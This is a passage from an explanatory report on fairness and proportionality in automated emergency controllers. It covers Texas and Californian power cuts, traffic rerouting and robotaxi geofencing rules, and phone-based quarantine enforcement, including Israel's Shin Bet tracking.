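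Operators had to cut some of the feeders reserved for the relays, which weakened the defence against another sudden failure. Skibell and Lee (2021), in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, report that many utilities left some neighbourhoods without power until the crisis was over. A controller could calculate from the forecast, a day before the first cut, whether there would be enough feeders to rotate. It could not create more feeders, but it could warn officials, while there was still time to open heated shelters, that some districts would be without power for days.

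### The gas sites that nobody had listed

Cutting power to gas sites made the shortage worse. Some wells and processing plants stopped, so gas-fired power stations received less fuel and generated less, and the utilities had to cut off more customers. ERCOT had not expected this, because it orders load shedding but does not choose which feeders to cut. The state's application form for critical status excluded "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying.

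The cuts caused at most part of the collapse in gas supply. FERC and NERC attribute 58% of the fall in gas production to freezing and other weather problems, and 23.5% to loss of power. Ice and fallen lines caused some of that power loss, and nobody knows how much the cuts caused. Of the gas-fired power stations that had fuel problems, 60% already had them before the first customers were cut off.

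That June, Texas passed a law requiring officials to map the electricity supply chain, update the map every year and write rules for listing gas sites as critical. Only sites prepared for a weather emergency can qualify, which is sensible, since keeping the power on at a well that will freeze anyway doesn't help. The law also requires load-shedding drills in summer and winter.

An optimiser working from the old list would have cut power to the same gas sites faster. A better design would trace each power station's gas supply back to the wells and compressors it depends on, and identify the feeders that power them. An AI agent could help by comparing maps, permits and meter records and proposing sites that seem to be missing from the list. It should do this before winter, while an engineer has time to check each proposal.

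### Who lost power in Texas

Skibell and Lee obtained outage figures from Austin's utility for the morning of 16 February. Across the whole city, there was no statistically significant link between income and outages. In two East Austin postal districts, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents, 62% and 77% of customers had no power, compared with 8% downtown. Photographs taken during the crisis showed this contrast, with downtown brightly lit beside a dark East Austin. But in some wealthy suburbs, 89% to 100% of customers had no power.

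To study the whole state, Shah (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used satellite images of lights at night. The method has four steps:

1. Collect images for the 13 months before the storm and for the nights of 15 to 18 February. Each pixel covers a square about 450 metres across.
2. Remove cloudy pixels and moonlit nights, and correct for snow, which reflected so much light that Texas looked twice as bright as usual during the blackout.
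3. For each pixel, subtract its usual brightness from its brightness in the storm, and divide by its usual variation (the standard deviation). A result below −1.6 counts as an outage, because that threshold best matched the totals that utilities had reported for each county.
4. Combine the results with census data for small areas, most of which have fewer than 2,000 people.

For example, a pixel that normally averages 20 units, with a standard deviation of 5, might fall to 10 in the storm. Its score is (10 − 20) ÷ 5 = −2, so the method records an outage.

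Shah found that minority areas were 1.5 to 3 times more likely to lose power than predominantly white ones. On average, about 33% of people in the areas with the largest minority share lost power, compared with 18% to 19% in predominantly white areas. The gap was widest among wealthy areas, where the estimated chance of losing power was 70% to 80% in those with a high minority share and 30% to 35% in mostly white ones. Race made little difference in low-income areas.

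The method did well when Shah tested it against other records. Its estimates for Austin closely followed the utility's figures. In Houston, where a company had more than 10,000 voltage sensors, about 89% of the squares the method marked as dark had an outage, but it missed about a quarter of the squares that had one. It works poorly in thinly populated areas, and clouds hid a fifth of the pixels on all four nights.

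An earlier version gave a higher figure. The Rockefeller Foundation's press release *Satellite imagery analysis reveals relationship between racial status and the power outages* (April 2021) reported that areas with a high minority share were four times more likely to lose power. The underlying analysis, which the foundation also published, estimated that 47% of people in those areas lost power, compared with 10% to 11% in predominantly white areas.

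That version used a shorter baseline, a cruder correction for snow and a fixed threshold of −2, and it recorded outages in places that had none. Its county totals had a correlation of 0.57 with the utilities' figures, compared with 0.84 in the later version. The fourfold gap it reported among poor areas did not appear in the later version. The range of 1.5 to 3 is therefore the one to cite.

*Disaster Response and Equity*, from the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, describes a study from Columbia and Stanford universities that also found a racial gap. The odds of an outage lasting at least 24 hours were 1.7 times higher for Black households than for white ones.

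None of this shows why the gap arose. A dark pixel looks the same whether a utility switched off the feeder, ice brought down the line or the residents left. When Shah compared areas within the same county, the link with race was much weaker, so part of the gap reflects which counties were hit hardest. Biased decisions, neglected equipment and the location of failed power stations could all have contributed.

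The energy consultant Alison Silverstein suggested to Skibell and Lee that utilities spared feeders with critical sites, and that feeders without them tend to serve more low-income residents. Shah found that a critical site in an area reduced the odds of an outage by about 16%, which gives this explanation limited support but is too little to explain the gap.

Utilities could settle much of the question by releasing records of which feeders they cut and when, but the utilities serving Houston and San Antonio declined to give Skibell and Lee neighbourhood figures. A controller should record the reason for each outage, so that investigators can separate the outages it ordered from those caused by storm damage. It should also compare the burden on different communities, because a controller with no data on race can still produce a racial gap in outages if its list of exempt feeders follows old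 patterns of segregation.

### Building fairness into the choice

*Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) applies leximin, a fairness rule that puts the worst-off first, to hours of electricity supply. In its example, three homes each need 2 kilowatts, but only 4 kilowatts are available. Home 2 gets its power through home 1, while home 3 has its own line. The leximin plan keeps home 1 on all the time and gives homes 2 and 3 half the time each. Home 1 gets more because switching it off would not give either of the others more time with power.

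Finding the best plan for thousands of homes is much harder. Hartman, Baghel and colleagues proved that even deciding whether every home can have power at least half the time is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. If supply is exactly half of total demand, for example, the plan works only if the homes can be split into two groups with equal demand, and finding such a split is a well-known hard problem. However, their algorithm can get as close to the best plan as the user wants in a reasonable time if the network branches like a tree.

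The model counts only the total hours of supply. In a freezing house, four separate hours without heating may be much safer than four in a row, so a designer would also need to limit the length of each cut.

Fairness can reduce the total amount of electricity delivered. The price of fairness is the fraction lost, (U − F) ÷ U, where U is the amount the most efficient plan delivers and F is the amount the fair plan delivers. If the efficient plan delivers 1,000 megawatt-hours and the fair one 950, the price is 5%. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on local grids, found that studies define fairness in many ways and seldom report its price. Network companies usually bear this loss, but customers in well-connected places sometimes do.

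*Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-offs of fairness in a simulated recovery from a disaster. It distinguishes horizontal fairness, which gives different areas a similar level of service, from vertical fairness, which gives more weight to people whom an outage would hurt more. In the simulation, six broken lines split a small network into seven areas, and repair crews have 24 hours to reconnect them.

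The cheapest plan repairs the lines that restore the most demand, but it leaves one small area that has no generator completely without power for 17 hours. Prioritizing the worst-served customers shortens that blackout to 10 hours by repairing the area's line sooner, but it delivers about 5.8% less electricity overall and raises the total cost of restoration by 52%.

A partial improvement was much cheaper. When Mao and colleagues capped the extra cost at 25%, the fairer plans cost 8.6% more and delivered about 1% less electricity. They achieved roughly two-fifths of the possible improvement for the worst-served customers. Regulators should therefore ask to see several plans, because they would miss compromises like these if they saw only the cheapest and the fairest.

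For vertical fairness, Mao and colleagues gave each part of the network a vulnerability score from 1 to 5. During an evening shortage, one plan kept a place scored 5 fully supplied and gave more of the cuts to places scored 1, without changing the repair schedule. The scores were random and the network was small, so the test shows how the method works but not what a real city would give up by using it. A neighbourhood score would also miss someone on an oxygen machine in a wealthy street.

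How repair crews are assigned also affects fairness. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya, 2026) divides a region so that each crew can expect a similar number of failures. Sending every job to the nearest depot would leave people waiting longer where the storm did the most damage.

### Wildfire shutoffs and medical equipment

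California utilities also switch off power lines in dry, windy weather to keep them from starting fires. According to a CPUC statement republished by YubaNet, the decision depends on humidity, wind, how dry the vegetation is and whether firefighters are available. i360Gov's *California PUC proposes guidelines for last resort de-energizations as wildfire season looms* reports that the proposed guidelines would require utilities to exhaust other options first. It also reports that shutting off transmission lines could black out San Francisco, which itself faces little danger from wildfires.

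Ordinary rotation does not work here, because cutting power to a safe district doesn't prevent a fire in a dangerous one, so the same communities can lose power repeatedly in a single season. But Molzahn (2022) points out in *Sharing the Load* that switching off any of many different combinations of lines may reduce total fire risk by about the same amount while cutting off different people. Molzahn's method balances fire risk, lost electricity and fairness, and updates the plan as the season goes on. It was designed using simulations of the 2021 season with Californian demand and real fire-risk forecasts.

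Suppose shutting off one set of power lines would reduce the risk of a fire by 40%, and shutting off another would reduce it by 39%. If the first option would black out a town for the third time in a month, the second seems fairer. But the difference of one percentage point could lead to deaths, so the regulator should decide how much extra fire risk is acceptable in order to share the outages, rather than leaving that choice to the optimiser.

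People who depend on medical equipment have the most to lose from long cuts. In Britain, households on the Priority Services Register, a list of customers who may need extra help, still lose power when their turn comes, according to National Grid's *Rota load disconnections*. The company advises people who depend on medical equipment to speak to their healthcare provider if they have no plan for a power cut. California planned in 2001 to warn home life-support users before a blackout, which would give them time to act but be of little use to someone with no battery and nowhere to go.

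Rotation makes battery backup easier to plan. A British cut lasts three hours and reconnection can take up to another hour, so a battery needs to last at least four hours and recharge before the next cut. No ordinary home battery would have lasted four days in Texas. When a controller forecasts that rotation will fail, the utility should therefore move these customers to a place with power, bring them generators or keep their feeders on.

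### Whether to cut data centres first

Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and some of their work can wait. In a hypothetical region with 10,000 MW of demand, 40% of it protected, a 1,000 MW shortage lasting 12 hours means that each unprotected feeder is off for two hours. If unprotected data centres reduce their demand by 600 MW for the whole period, the other unprotected customers need to give up only 400 of their 5,400 MW, and their outage falls to about 53 minutes.

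The moral case for this is strong when the work can wait. A cold, dark flat may harm someone's health, but delaying the training of an AI model for an evening does not. The operators can also agree to the cuts in advance, as some already do through the Emerald AI software. SCE encourages businesses to agree by exempting customers in a binding curtailment programme from rotating outages.

A data centre may run an ambulance dispatch system or hold hospital records. The UK Government allows data centres that are vital to essential services to apply for protection, on the condition that they reduce their demand to what those services need. This is a better rule than cutting off every data centre or sparing them all, but it requires the controller to know how much power the essential work uses and the operator to be able to switch off the rest. The utility should check both before an emergency,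 since operators have an interest in calling all their work essential.

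## Rerouting traffic

A traffic controller usually has less control than a grid operator, because drivers choose their own routes. A navigation app can only advise them, but a company with a driverless fleet can reroute all its cars at once.

### The fastest route for one driver and for everyone

Traffic engineers compare two ways of spreading cars over a road network. In a user equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching to another route. A system optimum has the lowest total travel time. *On the properties of path additions for traffic routing* (2022) calls the equilibrium fair and the optimum unfair, because the optimum makes some drivers take longer than others on the same trip for everyone else's benefit.

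In an invented example, 1,000 cars have to cross a town. A short road takes 10 + x/50 minutes when x cars use it, and a long road always takes 25 minutes.

If drivers choose their own routes, they keep joining the short road until it is no faster than the long one. That happens at 750 cars, when both roads take 25 minutes (10 + 750/50 = 25).

If x of the 1,000 drivers take the short road, the total travel time in minutes is x(10 + x/50) + 25(1,000 − x), which is lowest when x is 375. The short road then takes 17.5 minutes and the average falls to 22.2 minutes, but the 625 drivers on the long road take 7.5 minutes longer than those on the short road.

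Those 625 drivers also took 25 minutes under free choice, so they are no worse off, though they can complain of unequal treatment. This is true only because traffic never slows the long road. If that road took 24 + y/250 minutes with y cars on it, free choice would still give everyone 25 minutes, but at the optimum 542 cars would take the long road at 26.2 minutes each. Their drivers would lose more than a minute so that the others could save nearly six.

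Commuters could share the burden by taking turns on the long road. In the first version of the example, a driver who took it on five days out of eight would average 22.2 minutes. But people usually make an emergency trip only once, so a controller needs another way to limit each person's burden.

### Capping the detour

Suppose the long trip may take at most 1.2 times as long as the short one. The controller then has to leave 542 cars on the short road, which brings the average trip to 22.7 minutes and keeps about 80% of the possible gain.

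| Limit on the long trip, relative to the short one | Cars on the short road | Average time (minutes) | Gap between the roads (minutes) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 750 | 25.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 636 | 23.6 | 2.3 | 51% |
| 1.2 | 542 | 22.7 | 4.2 | 80% |
| 1.3 | 462 | 22.3 | 5.8 | 95% |
| None | 375 | 22.2 | 7.5 | 100% |

The first diversions bring most of the gain. With 750 cars on the short road, a driver who switches to the long one loses no time and saves the other 749 about 1.2 seconds each, or 15 minutes in total. Once only 375 cars remain there, a driver who switches loses 7.5 minutes and saves the others 7.5 minutes in total, so there is no net gain.

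*Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) surveys research on limits like this, which Jahn and colleagues began. Their method gives each road a fixed "normal" length and allows only routes whose normal length is at most a set percentage longer than the shortest route's. A road's normal length is usually its distance, its travel time when empty or its travel time when drivers choose their routes freely.

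In the example, this choice determines whether a limit of 1.2 would allow the optimum. The long road takes 2.5 times as long as the short one when both are empty, so a limit based on empty roads would rule it out. All 1,000 cars would then take the short road and need 30 minutes, compared with 25 minutes when drivers choose freely. Both roads take 25 minutes under free choice, so a limit based on those times would allow the optimum, in which the long trip takes 1.43 times as long as the short one.

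*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) limits the ratio between drivers' actual travel times, as the table does. This protects drivers better but is probably hard to compute, since even the version with fixed lengths is NP-hard. The paper makes the usual assumption that demand stays constant over time, which fails when thousands of people set off at once. A controller should therefore measure actual travel times during an emergency and correct its plan when their ratio exceeds the limit.

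The same method could work outside traffic. A controller minimises total harm but rejects any plan that puts too much of a burden on one person. For rotating power cuts, the limit could be that no unprotected feeder is off for more than 1.2 times as long as another. A limit of 1 would mean that all unprotected feeders are off for the same length of time, and with no limit the controller would minimise total harm regardless of how it is distributed.

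A designer still has to choose what to cap. A cap ratio of 1.2 allows two extra minutes on a ten-minute trip but an extra hour on a five-hour one, so long trips may also need a limit in minutes. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (2026) studies an average measure, but an average can look good even when a few people fare very badly. Any uniform limit also ignores need, because four extra minutes hardly matter to a commuter but could matter to someone in labour.

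Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) reports that Google researchers tested system-wide routing by using Google Maps to reroute a small share of drivers in ten US cities to spread traffic more evenly. Smith (2026), in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, an article on a conservative opinion site, acknowledges that congestion improved but objects that nobody asked the drivers. The objection is fair, because people who ask an app for the fastest route expect to get it. A company that wants to reroute drivers for the common good should tell them so and say how many minutes the detour may add.

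### Ambulances, closures and residential streets

Minimising total travel time is a poor objective in an emergency because it gives every minute the same weight. Signal priority turns the lights green for an approaching ambulance and holds other traffic. In a hypothetical case, an ambulance passes six junctions, and at each one 40 cars wait an extra 30 seconds. The drivers lose 120 minutes in total to save the ambulance three. A controller that minimised total travel time would not give the ambulance priority, even though those three minutes could decide whether the patient lives and no driver loses more than half a minute.

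A few limits should hold even when the controller is making way for an ambulance. For example, it must still give pedestrians enough time to finish crossing, because cutting that time short would endanger people who cannot see the reason for the change.

Total travel time also leaves out people who are not driving. In September 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent drivers down a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents of three Perthshire villages could not leave their homes. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes days of major traffic problems. The same diversion would have trapped the villagers even if the closure had been real. A controller therefore needs a limit on the traffic it sends down each street, as well as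 a limit for each driver. The street limit should be low enough that residents can get out and an ambulance can get in.

California bars driverless trucks from local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less unless the road lies on a direct route to a depot or similar site. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the restriction does not apply when first responders direct a truck onto such a road or when there is a designated detour. This is a sensible way to write a limit for emergencies because it specifies who may lift the limit and does not let the trucking company's software decide to do so.

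### How navigation apps sent drivers towards wildfires

In December 2017 the Skirball Fire closed Interstate 405 in Los Angeles. Police warned people not to rely on navigation apps after some drivers trying to get round the fire ended up in neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders, according to LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). A city councilman said in a motion that the apps had also caused congestion where officials were ordering streets closed, Orange County Coast reported.

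The apps were working as designed. USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) explains that Waze, an app owned by Google, moves drivers to quieter roads when it detects gridlock. LAist suggests that the algorithms may have favored roads in the path of the flames because those roads were empty and nobody had sent the companies the borders of the evacuation zone. The companies keep their algorithms secret, so this is an inference, but a convincing one. A controller should treat a road that suddenly empties near a fire as a warning until someone confirms that it is open.

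The city's data also arrived slowly. Its transport department shared closures with Waze, but each report passed through several checks, starting with officers on the ground. Dropping the checks would make false closures like the one in Perthshire more likely. In a fire, though, a missed closure can kill people, whereas a needless detour delays most drivers by a few minutes. The app could steer drivers away from a reported closure at once and cancel the diversion if nobody confirms the closure within, say, 15 minutes.

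The companies responded quickly and then made longer-term changes:

- That week Waze worked with the city and marked about 150 road segments as closed, although Carrier Management (2017) noted that the fires were moving too fast for it to keep up easily.
- Google told Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) that it used both algorithms and manual methods to account for closures. Google Maps now warns drivers when their chosen route enters an area affected by a wildfire, flood or earthquake, according to Google.
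- Waze has added evacuation zones. Officials supply the boundaries and email the company to switch a zone on. Drivers get a warning if their destination is inside, and the default route goes around the zone even if that takes longer.
- More than 100 communities share road closures through the mapping company Esri, and since July 2026 they have been able to pass them on to Google Maps and Waze, as Mitchell, in *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*, reports.

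Waze still lets drivers choose a route through an evacuation zone unless the roads are marked as closed. This respects people who have a good reason to go in, such as a firefighter or someone fetching an elderly parent, while protecting the many drivers who follow the default route.

Automatic rerouting is weakest in wildfires, the kind of emergency that prompted the complaints, because it relies on boundaries that officials send in beforehand. Waze lists pilots only in New York City, Florida, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia Beach. Officials there can map hurricane zones years ahead, but they cannot do that for a wildfire. Waze warns that if a zone changes during an emergency, it may still send drivers through until the map is updated.

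### California's rules for driverless fleets

Driverless cars have caused similar trouble. In June 2026 a robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, apparently drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke, and the company recalled all its vehicles (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*). NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, said it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters.

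California passed a law on this in 2024, and its main provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. The text published by FindLaw sets out what a company with driverless cars must do:

- A remote human operator has to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds whenever the cars are on public roads.
- Each car needs a two-way voice device, so that an official standing beside it can also reach an operator within 30 seconds.
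- The operator must be able to stop the car, let the official move it or move it as the official directs.
- An official can send an emergency geofencing message, which identifies an area that the cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet.

The two-minute deadline is for the company to issue its instruction, not for the cars to leave the zone. A car 1.5 kilometres from the edge, in traffic moving at 10 kilometres per hour, needs another nine minutes to get out. A fire chief therefore cannot assume that the area is clear when the deadline passes.

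The cars could also get in each other's way. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which Bryant Walker Smith wrote after robotaxis stalled in San Francisco in December 2025, warns against treating each car as independent of the rest of the system. If 50 cars all take the quickest way out of a zone, they may jam the street the fire engines need. The company should spread them over several exits and keep the responders' route free, even if some cars take longer to leave.

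Enforcement is uneven. San Francisco's transport agency objected that companies would not have to submit data showing how often they met the 30-second standard (SFMTA, 2025). A newer rule penalises companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). That limit is generous, given that a delay of a few minutes can be fatal.

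California's Department of Motor Vehicles can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or driving in bad weather. Previously it could only suspend or revoke the whole permit, which it rarely did. In November 2026 it ordered Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", after what the company called encounters with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). A narrower power like this makes it easier to pass the necessity step of the proportionality test, because officials can address one danger without stopping the whole service.

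### Who may close a zone, and what prevents misuse

The law allows dispatchers, peace officers and first responders, among others, to send geofencing messages. This is reasonable, because the first officer at a gas leak cannot wait for a supervisor, but it means that thousands of people can redirect several companies' fleets.

The law allows these messages only in an emergency, which it defines as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. An earlier version of the bill listed specific grounds for a message, such as a collision or an obstruction on the road, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The final definition is more flexible but gives a company less to check a message against.

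Each message must also state how long the closure will last, based on a reasonable assessment, and officials can extend it. The California DMV first proposed keeping a zone closed until the requesting agency cleared it, but SFMTA objected that this would burden busy dispatchers. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms that the department went back to the law's version. A company should still ask the agency shortly before a message expires whether the danger is over, so that its cars do not drive back into a fire.

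The law is weaker on false or unjustified messages. It sets no method for checking that a message is genuine, no maximum size for a zone and no penalty for an official who closes one without good reason. A company that disobeys may lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Its staff also have only two minutes to act, so they will comply with almost any message. An officer could probably use one to keep camera-carrying cars away from a peaceful protest, even though the law doesn't count such a protest as an emergency.

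Agencies have to notify a company before they start sending messages, and the company then has 30 business days to give them the information they need. The company could issue each agency its own credentials at this point. If a message covers a small zone, the company should obey it first and call the agency back immediately, because a false message would only send passengers on a short detour, while ignoring a real one could block an ambulance. A false message covering half a city could strand thousands of people, so a second official should have to confirm any zone that large. The regulator would need to write an exception for this, since the law gives companies no extra time for large zones.

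Seattle is testing a system that takes the locations of emergency zones from 911 data and shares them in near real time with driverless vehicles and mapping companies, according to the Seattle Department of Transportation's *Seattle keeps emergency scenes clear by alerting smart vehicles of incidents* (2025). Using 911 data makes zones harder to forge, but it could reveal which home an ambulance is visiting unless the city blurs the location.

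### Passengers inside the zone

Cars already inside a closed zone must leave and no others may enter, but the law has no rule about their passengers. For example, a father might be riding home in a driverless car to collect his child when firefighters close the area around his house. A taxi driver might drop him at the edge of the zone or ask a police officer to let them through, but the driverless car will turn round, and he cannot steer it.

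Whoever controls a car also has some control over its passengers. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Waymo carrying teenagers who were allegedly drinking and firing water-bead guns contacted the police and waited in a car park until officers arrived. An official who immobilises a car in a smoky street may trap its passengers in far greater danger.

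A company should therefore tell passengers at once why their car has changed course and let them get out wherever it can stop safely. The father should be able to get out at the edge of the zone and speak to an officer. California has required a voice link between passengers and remote operators since 2018, which helps if an operator is free to answer. Before stopping a car on an official's order, the operator should check whether anyone is inside and, if so, whether they can leave safely.

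A ban on entry can also cut off people waiting inside the zone for a ride. After a burst water main they can walk to the edge, but in a wildfire some may have no other way out. Officials need a way to let selected cars in to collect them. With the geofencing message, they can only order cars to leave or stay away. An official could phone the company and have an operator send a car in, but during a fast-moving fire few dispatchers would have time to do that for each passenger.

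## Enforcing quarantine

An AI agent enforcing quarantine acts on a named person and may keep that person indoors for two weeks, whereas a traffic controller closes a street to every driver there. The quarantine agent needs personal data that a grid relay does not, such as a test result, a home address and the location of a phone. Officials also cannot rotate the burden among residents, as they can with power cuts, because confining a healthy neighbour instead would protect nobody.

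Strictly, quarantine separates people who may have caught an infection, and isolation separates people known to have it. Software can help identify who should stay at home and check that they do. If it picks out the wrong person, they are confined needlessly, and if it wrongly reports that someone left home, an innocent person is accused of an offence.

### What courts have allowed

American courts often start from *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), a vaccination case. In 1902 the health board of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered vaccination for all residents who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897. Henning Jacobson refused and faced prosecution. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2, reasoning that a community may defend itself against an epidemic and that a legislature may leave the details to a health board.

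The same opinion set limits. In a passage quoted in Reason's *When the Supreme Court Upheld a Compulsory Vaccination Law*, the judges said that courts may have to step in if officials act in an "arbitrary, unreasonable manner" or go far beyond what safety requires. The Supreme Court also presumed that legislators intend exceptions wherever applying a law literally would be oppressive. Software makes only the exceptions written into it, so a controller that enforces quarantine needs a person who can grant others. Jacobson's penalty was a $5 fine, so the case is weak support for confining people.

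Five years earlier, a federal court had struck down a quarantine. San Francisco's health board attributed nine deaths to bubonic plague and closed off 12 blocks of Chinatown, where more than 10,000 people lived. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson et al* (1900), the Circuit Court for Northern California gave two reasons for ending it:

- The measure was unreasonable, because people inside the cordon mixed freely and would spread any plague among themselves. Officials normally closed off an infected house, and the court let them go on doing that.
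- It was discriminatory. The order applied to everyone in the district, but on Stockton Street the cordon ran behind certain buildings so as to leave out two that belonged to people of another race.

The judge personally doubted that there was any plague but left the question to the health board. This was wise, because plague had reached the city.

European law sets a stricter test for detention. In 1995 a Swedish court ordered a man with HIV into hospital isolation after he had missed five appointments with the county medical officer. Courts kept extending the order for almost seven years, though he repeatedly ran away and spent only about a year and a half of that time confined. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may detain someone to stop an infection from spreading only as a last resort, after it has considered milder measures and found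 them insufficient. Sweden gave no example of a milder measure it had considered in those years, so the Court found that Sweden had violated his right to liberty. According to HHR Guide's *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient*, the World Health Organization likewise accepts compulsory isolation for drug-resistant tuberculosis only after all voluntary measures have failed.

The Swedish case is also a warning about risk scores. Officials predicted that the man would infect others, but there was no evidence that he infected anybody during his years at large. One psychiatrist had said that people could only guess at the risk, and that his behavior when free was the best evidence. Designers should not let a controller treat its own forecast that someone will break quarantine as proof that milder measures have failed.

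### Review under US federal rules

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can quarantine people who arrive from abroad or travel between states. Under CDC's *Control of Communicable Diseases* (2017), the agency must issue a written order within 72 hours of apprehending someone. It must explain its reasons, provide an interpreter if necessary and, on request, give the person a copy of the whole record. Only a licensed health worker may perform a medical examination, and the person must give informed consent.

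The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory reassessment of a Federal order for quarantine, isolation, or conditional release* (2017) then requires a different official to reassess the order within 72 hours of its delivery and decide whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. If that official keeps the order, the person can ask for a medical review. The reviewer examines the evidence, considers less restrictive alternatives and writes a report, and the CDC then makes the final decision. People on low incomes get a medical professional and a lawyer at public expense.

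These safeguards are good but can be slow. The two deadlines together allow six days, nearly half of a two-week quarantine, to pass before a second official looks at the case. A controller could shorten the wait by assembling the travel records and test results within minutes.

An AI agent could not replace the reviewer, who must be a doctor, a nurse practitioner or a similar professional. The rules do allow electronic monitoring of people on conditional release, whom officials supervise but do not hold. Permitted methods include text messages, webcams and wearable trackers.

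### Phones, selfies and wristbands

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments used phones to check that people stayed at home. A phone's location does not show where its owner is, so each government needed a way to confirm that people had their phones with them.

Taiwan used signals from mobile phone masts to set up an electronic fence around the home of each person in quarantine. If a phone left the area or switched off, the system alerted the police and local officials, who aimed to respond within 15 minutes. Officials also called people as often as twice a day in case they had gone out without their phones. One student whose battery ran out while he slept woke to find police officers at his door.

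South Korea's quarantine app used GPS to alert a case officer when someone left home. Some people left their phones behind, so in April 2020 the government introduced a wristband that connected to the phone. The wristband was meant for people who had broken quarantine, and those who refused to wear it had to move to a government facility and pay for their stay. Starting with the app and adding the wristband only after a violation fits the last-resort test better than giving everyone a wristband on the first day.

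Poland's quarantine app asked people at unpredictable times to take a selfie within 20 minutes. It checked the face and the location, and a missed request could lead to a police visit. The app was optional at first but soon became compulsory for most people in quarantine. A selfie shows only that the right person is at home at that moment, and people who are ill may sleep through the request.

### How Israel's tracking chose whom to isolate

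In March 2020, Israel's government let the General Security Service (Shin Bet), its domestic security agency, use a counter-terrorism tool that tracked the country's mobile phones. When somebody tested positive, the agency retraced that person's movements over the previous two weeks and looked for anyone who had been within two metres of them for at least 15 minutes. The Health Ministry then texted those people an order to isolate. Toch (2020) explains in *Eroding Trust* that the message gave neither the place nor the exact time of the contact, and that people could appeal only by phone.

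Phone location is too coarse for this. Privacy International's *Israel* points out that it cannot distinguish two people in one room from two people on either side of a door during a food delivery. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) reports that the tool also flagged people who lived on different floors of the same building. So although the tool applied the same rule to every phone, residents of apartment blocks probably ran a higher risk of a wrongful order than people in detached houses. A health authority that wants to avoid the discrimination in *Jew Ho* should measure a controller's error rate by neighbourhood, housing type and ethnic group.

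Israel's health ministry sent 70,949 quarantine messages in the first week after tracking resumed in July 2020. About a third of the recipients appealed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*. The ministry upheld 54% of the appeals and released close to 12,000 people, so at least one message in six was wrong. Shindman's *Israel's corona tracking in chaos as healthy people ordered into quarantine* reports that the ministry's phone system crashed under the calls. The true share of errors may therefore be higher, because not everyone with a good case could get through. Some recipients sued over lost earnings, including one who lived in London, according to Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020).

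Israel National News reported that, by the time of a later Supreme Court hearing, tracking had sent 757,000 people into isolation and people had appealed about a third of the orders. According to Verfassungsblog, about 40% of the messages proved unjustified when examined. If that share applies to the appeals, about 100,000 people received wrongful orders. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute also estimated at least 100,000, according to Deccan Herald's *Israel's coronavirus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms*.

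The benefit is harder to establish. The Israeli State Comptroller's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* reports that by early August 2020 the agency had located 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719 tested positive. That is 3.5%, compared with about 24% of the contacts officials found by interviewing patients. Tracking thus isolated about 28 people for each infection it found, and interviews about four. Quarantine has to start before anyone knows who is infected, so isolating a contact who stays healthy is not necessarily a mistake. But the more people officials confine for each infection they find, the harder it is to call the measure proportionate.

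The gap between the two methods may be smaller than it appears from these figures. The Health Ministry calculated a rate of 7.3% for tracking in its second period, after adjusting for family members and duplicates. Its later figures for traditional tracing, which Deccan Herald reports and Altshuler disputes, were 63,000 infections among 900,000 people, or 7%.

Tracking also found many people whom interviewers would have found anyway. The Comptroller credits tracking with locating almost 30% of confirmed patients, but by December 2020 only 7% of detected cases had come from surveillance alone, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News (2021).

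### The Israeli Supreme Court's limits

The legal basis for tracking changed several times. In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), Israel's Supreme Court accepted as a stopgap a government decision that authorised the agency to track patients and their contacts, but it required legislation for tracking to continue beyond 30 April.

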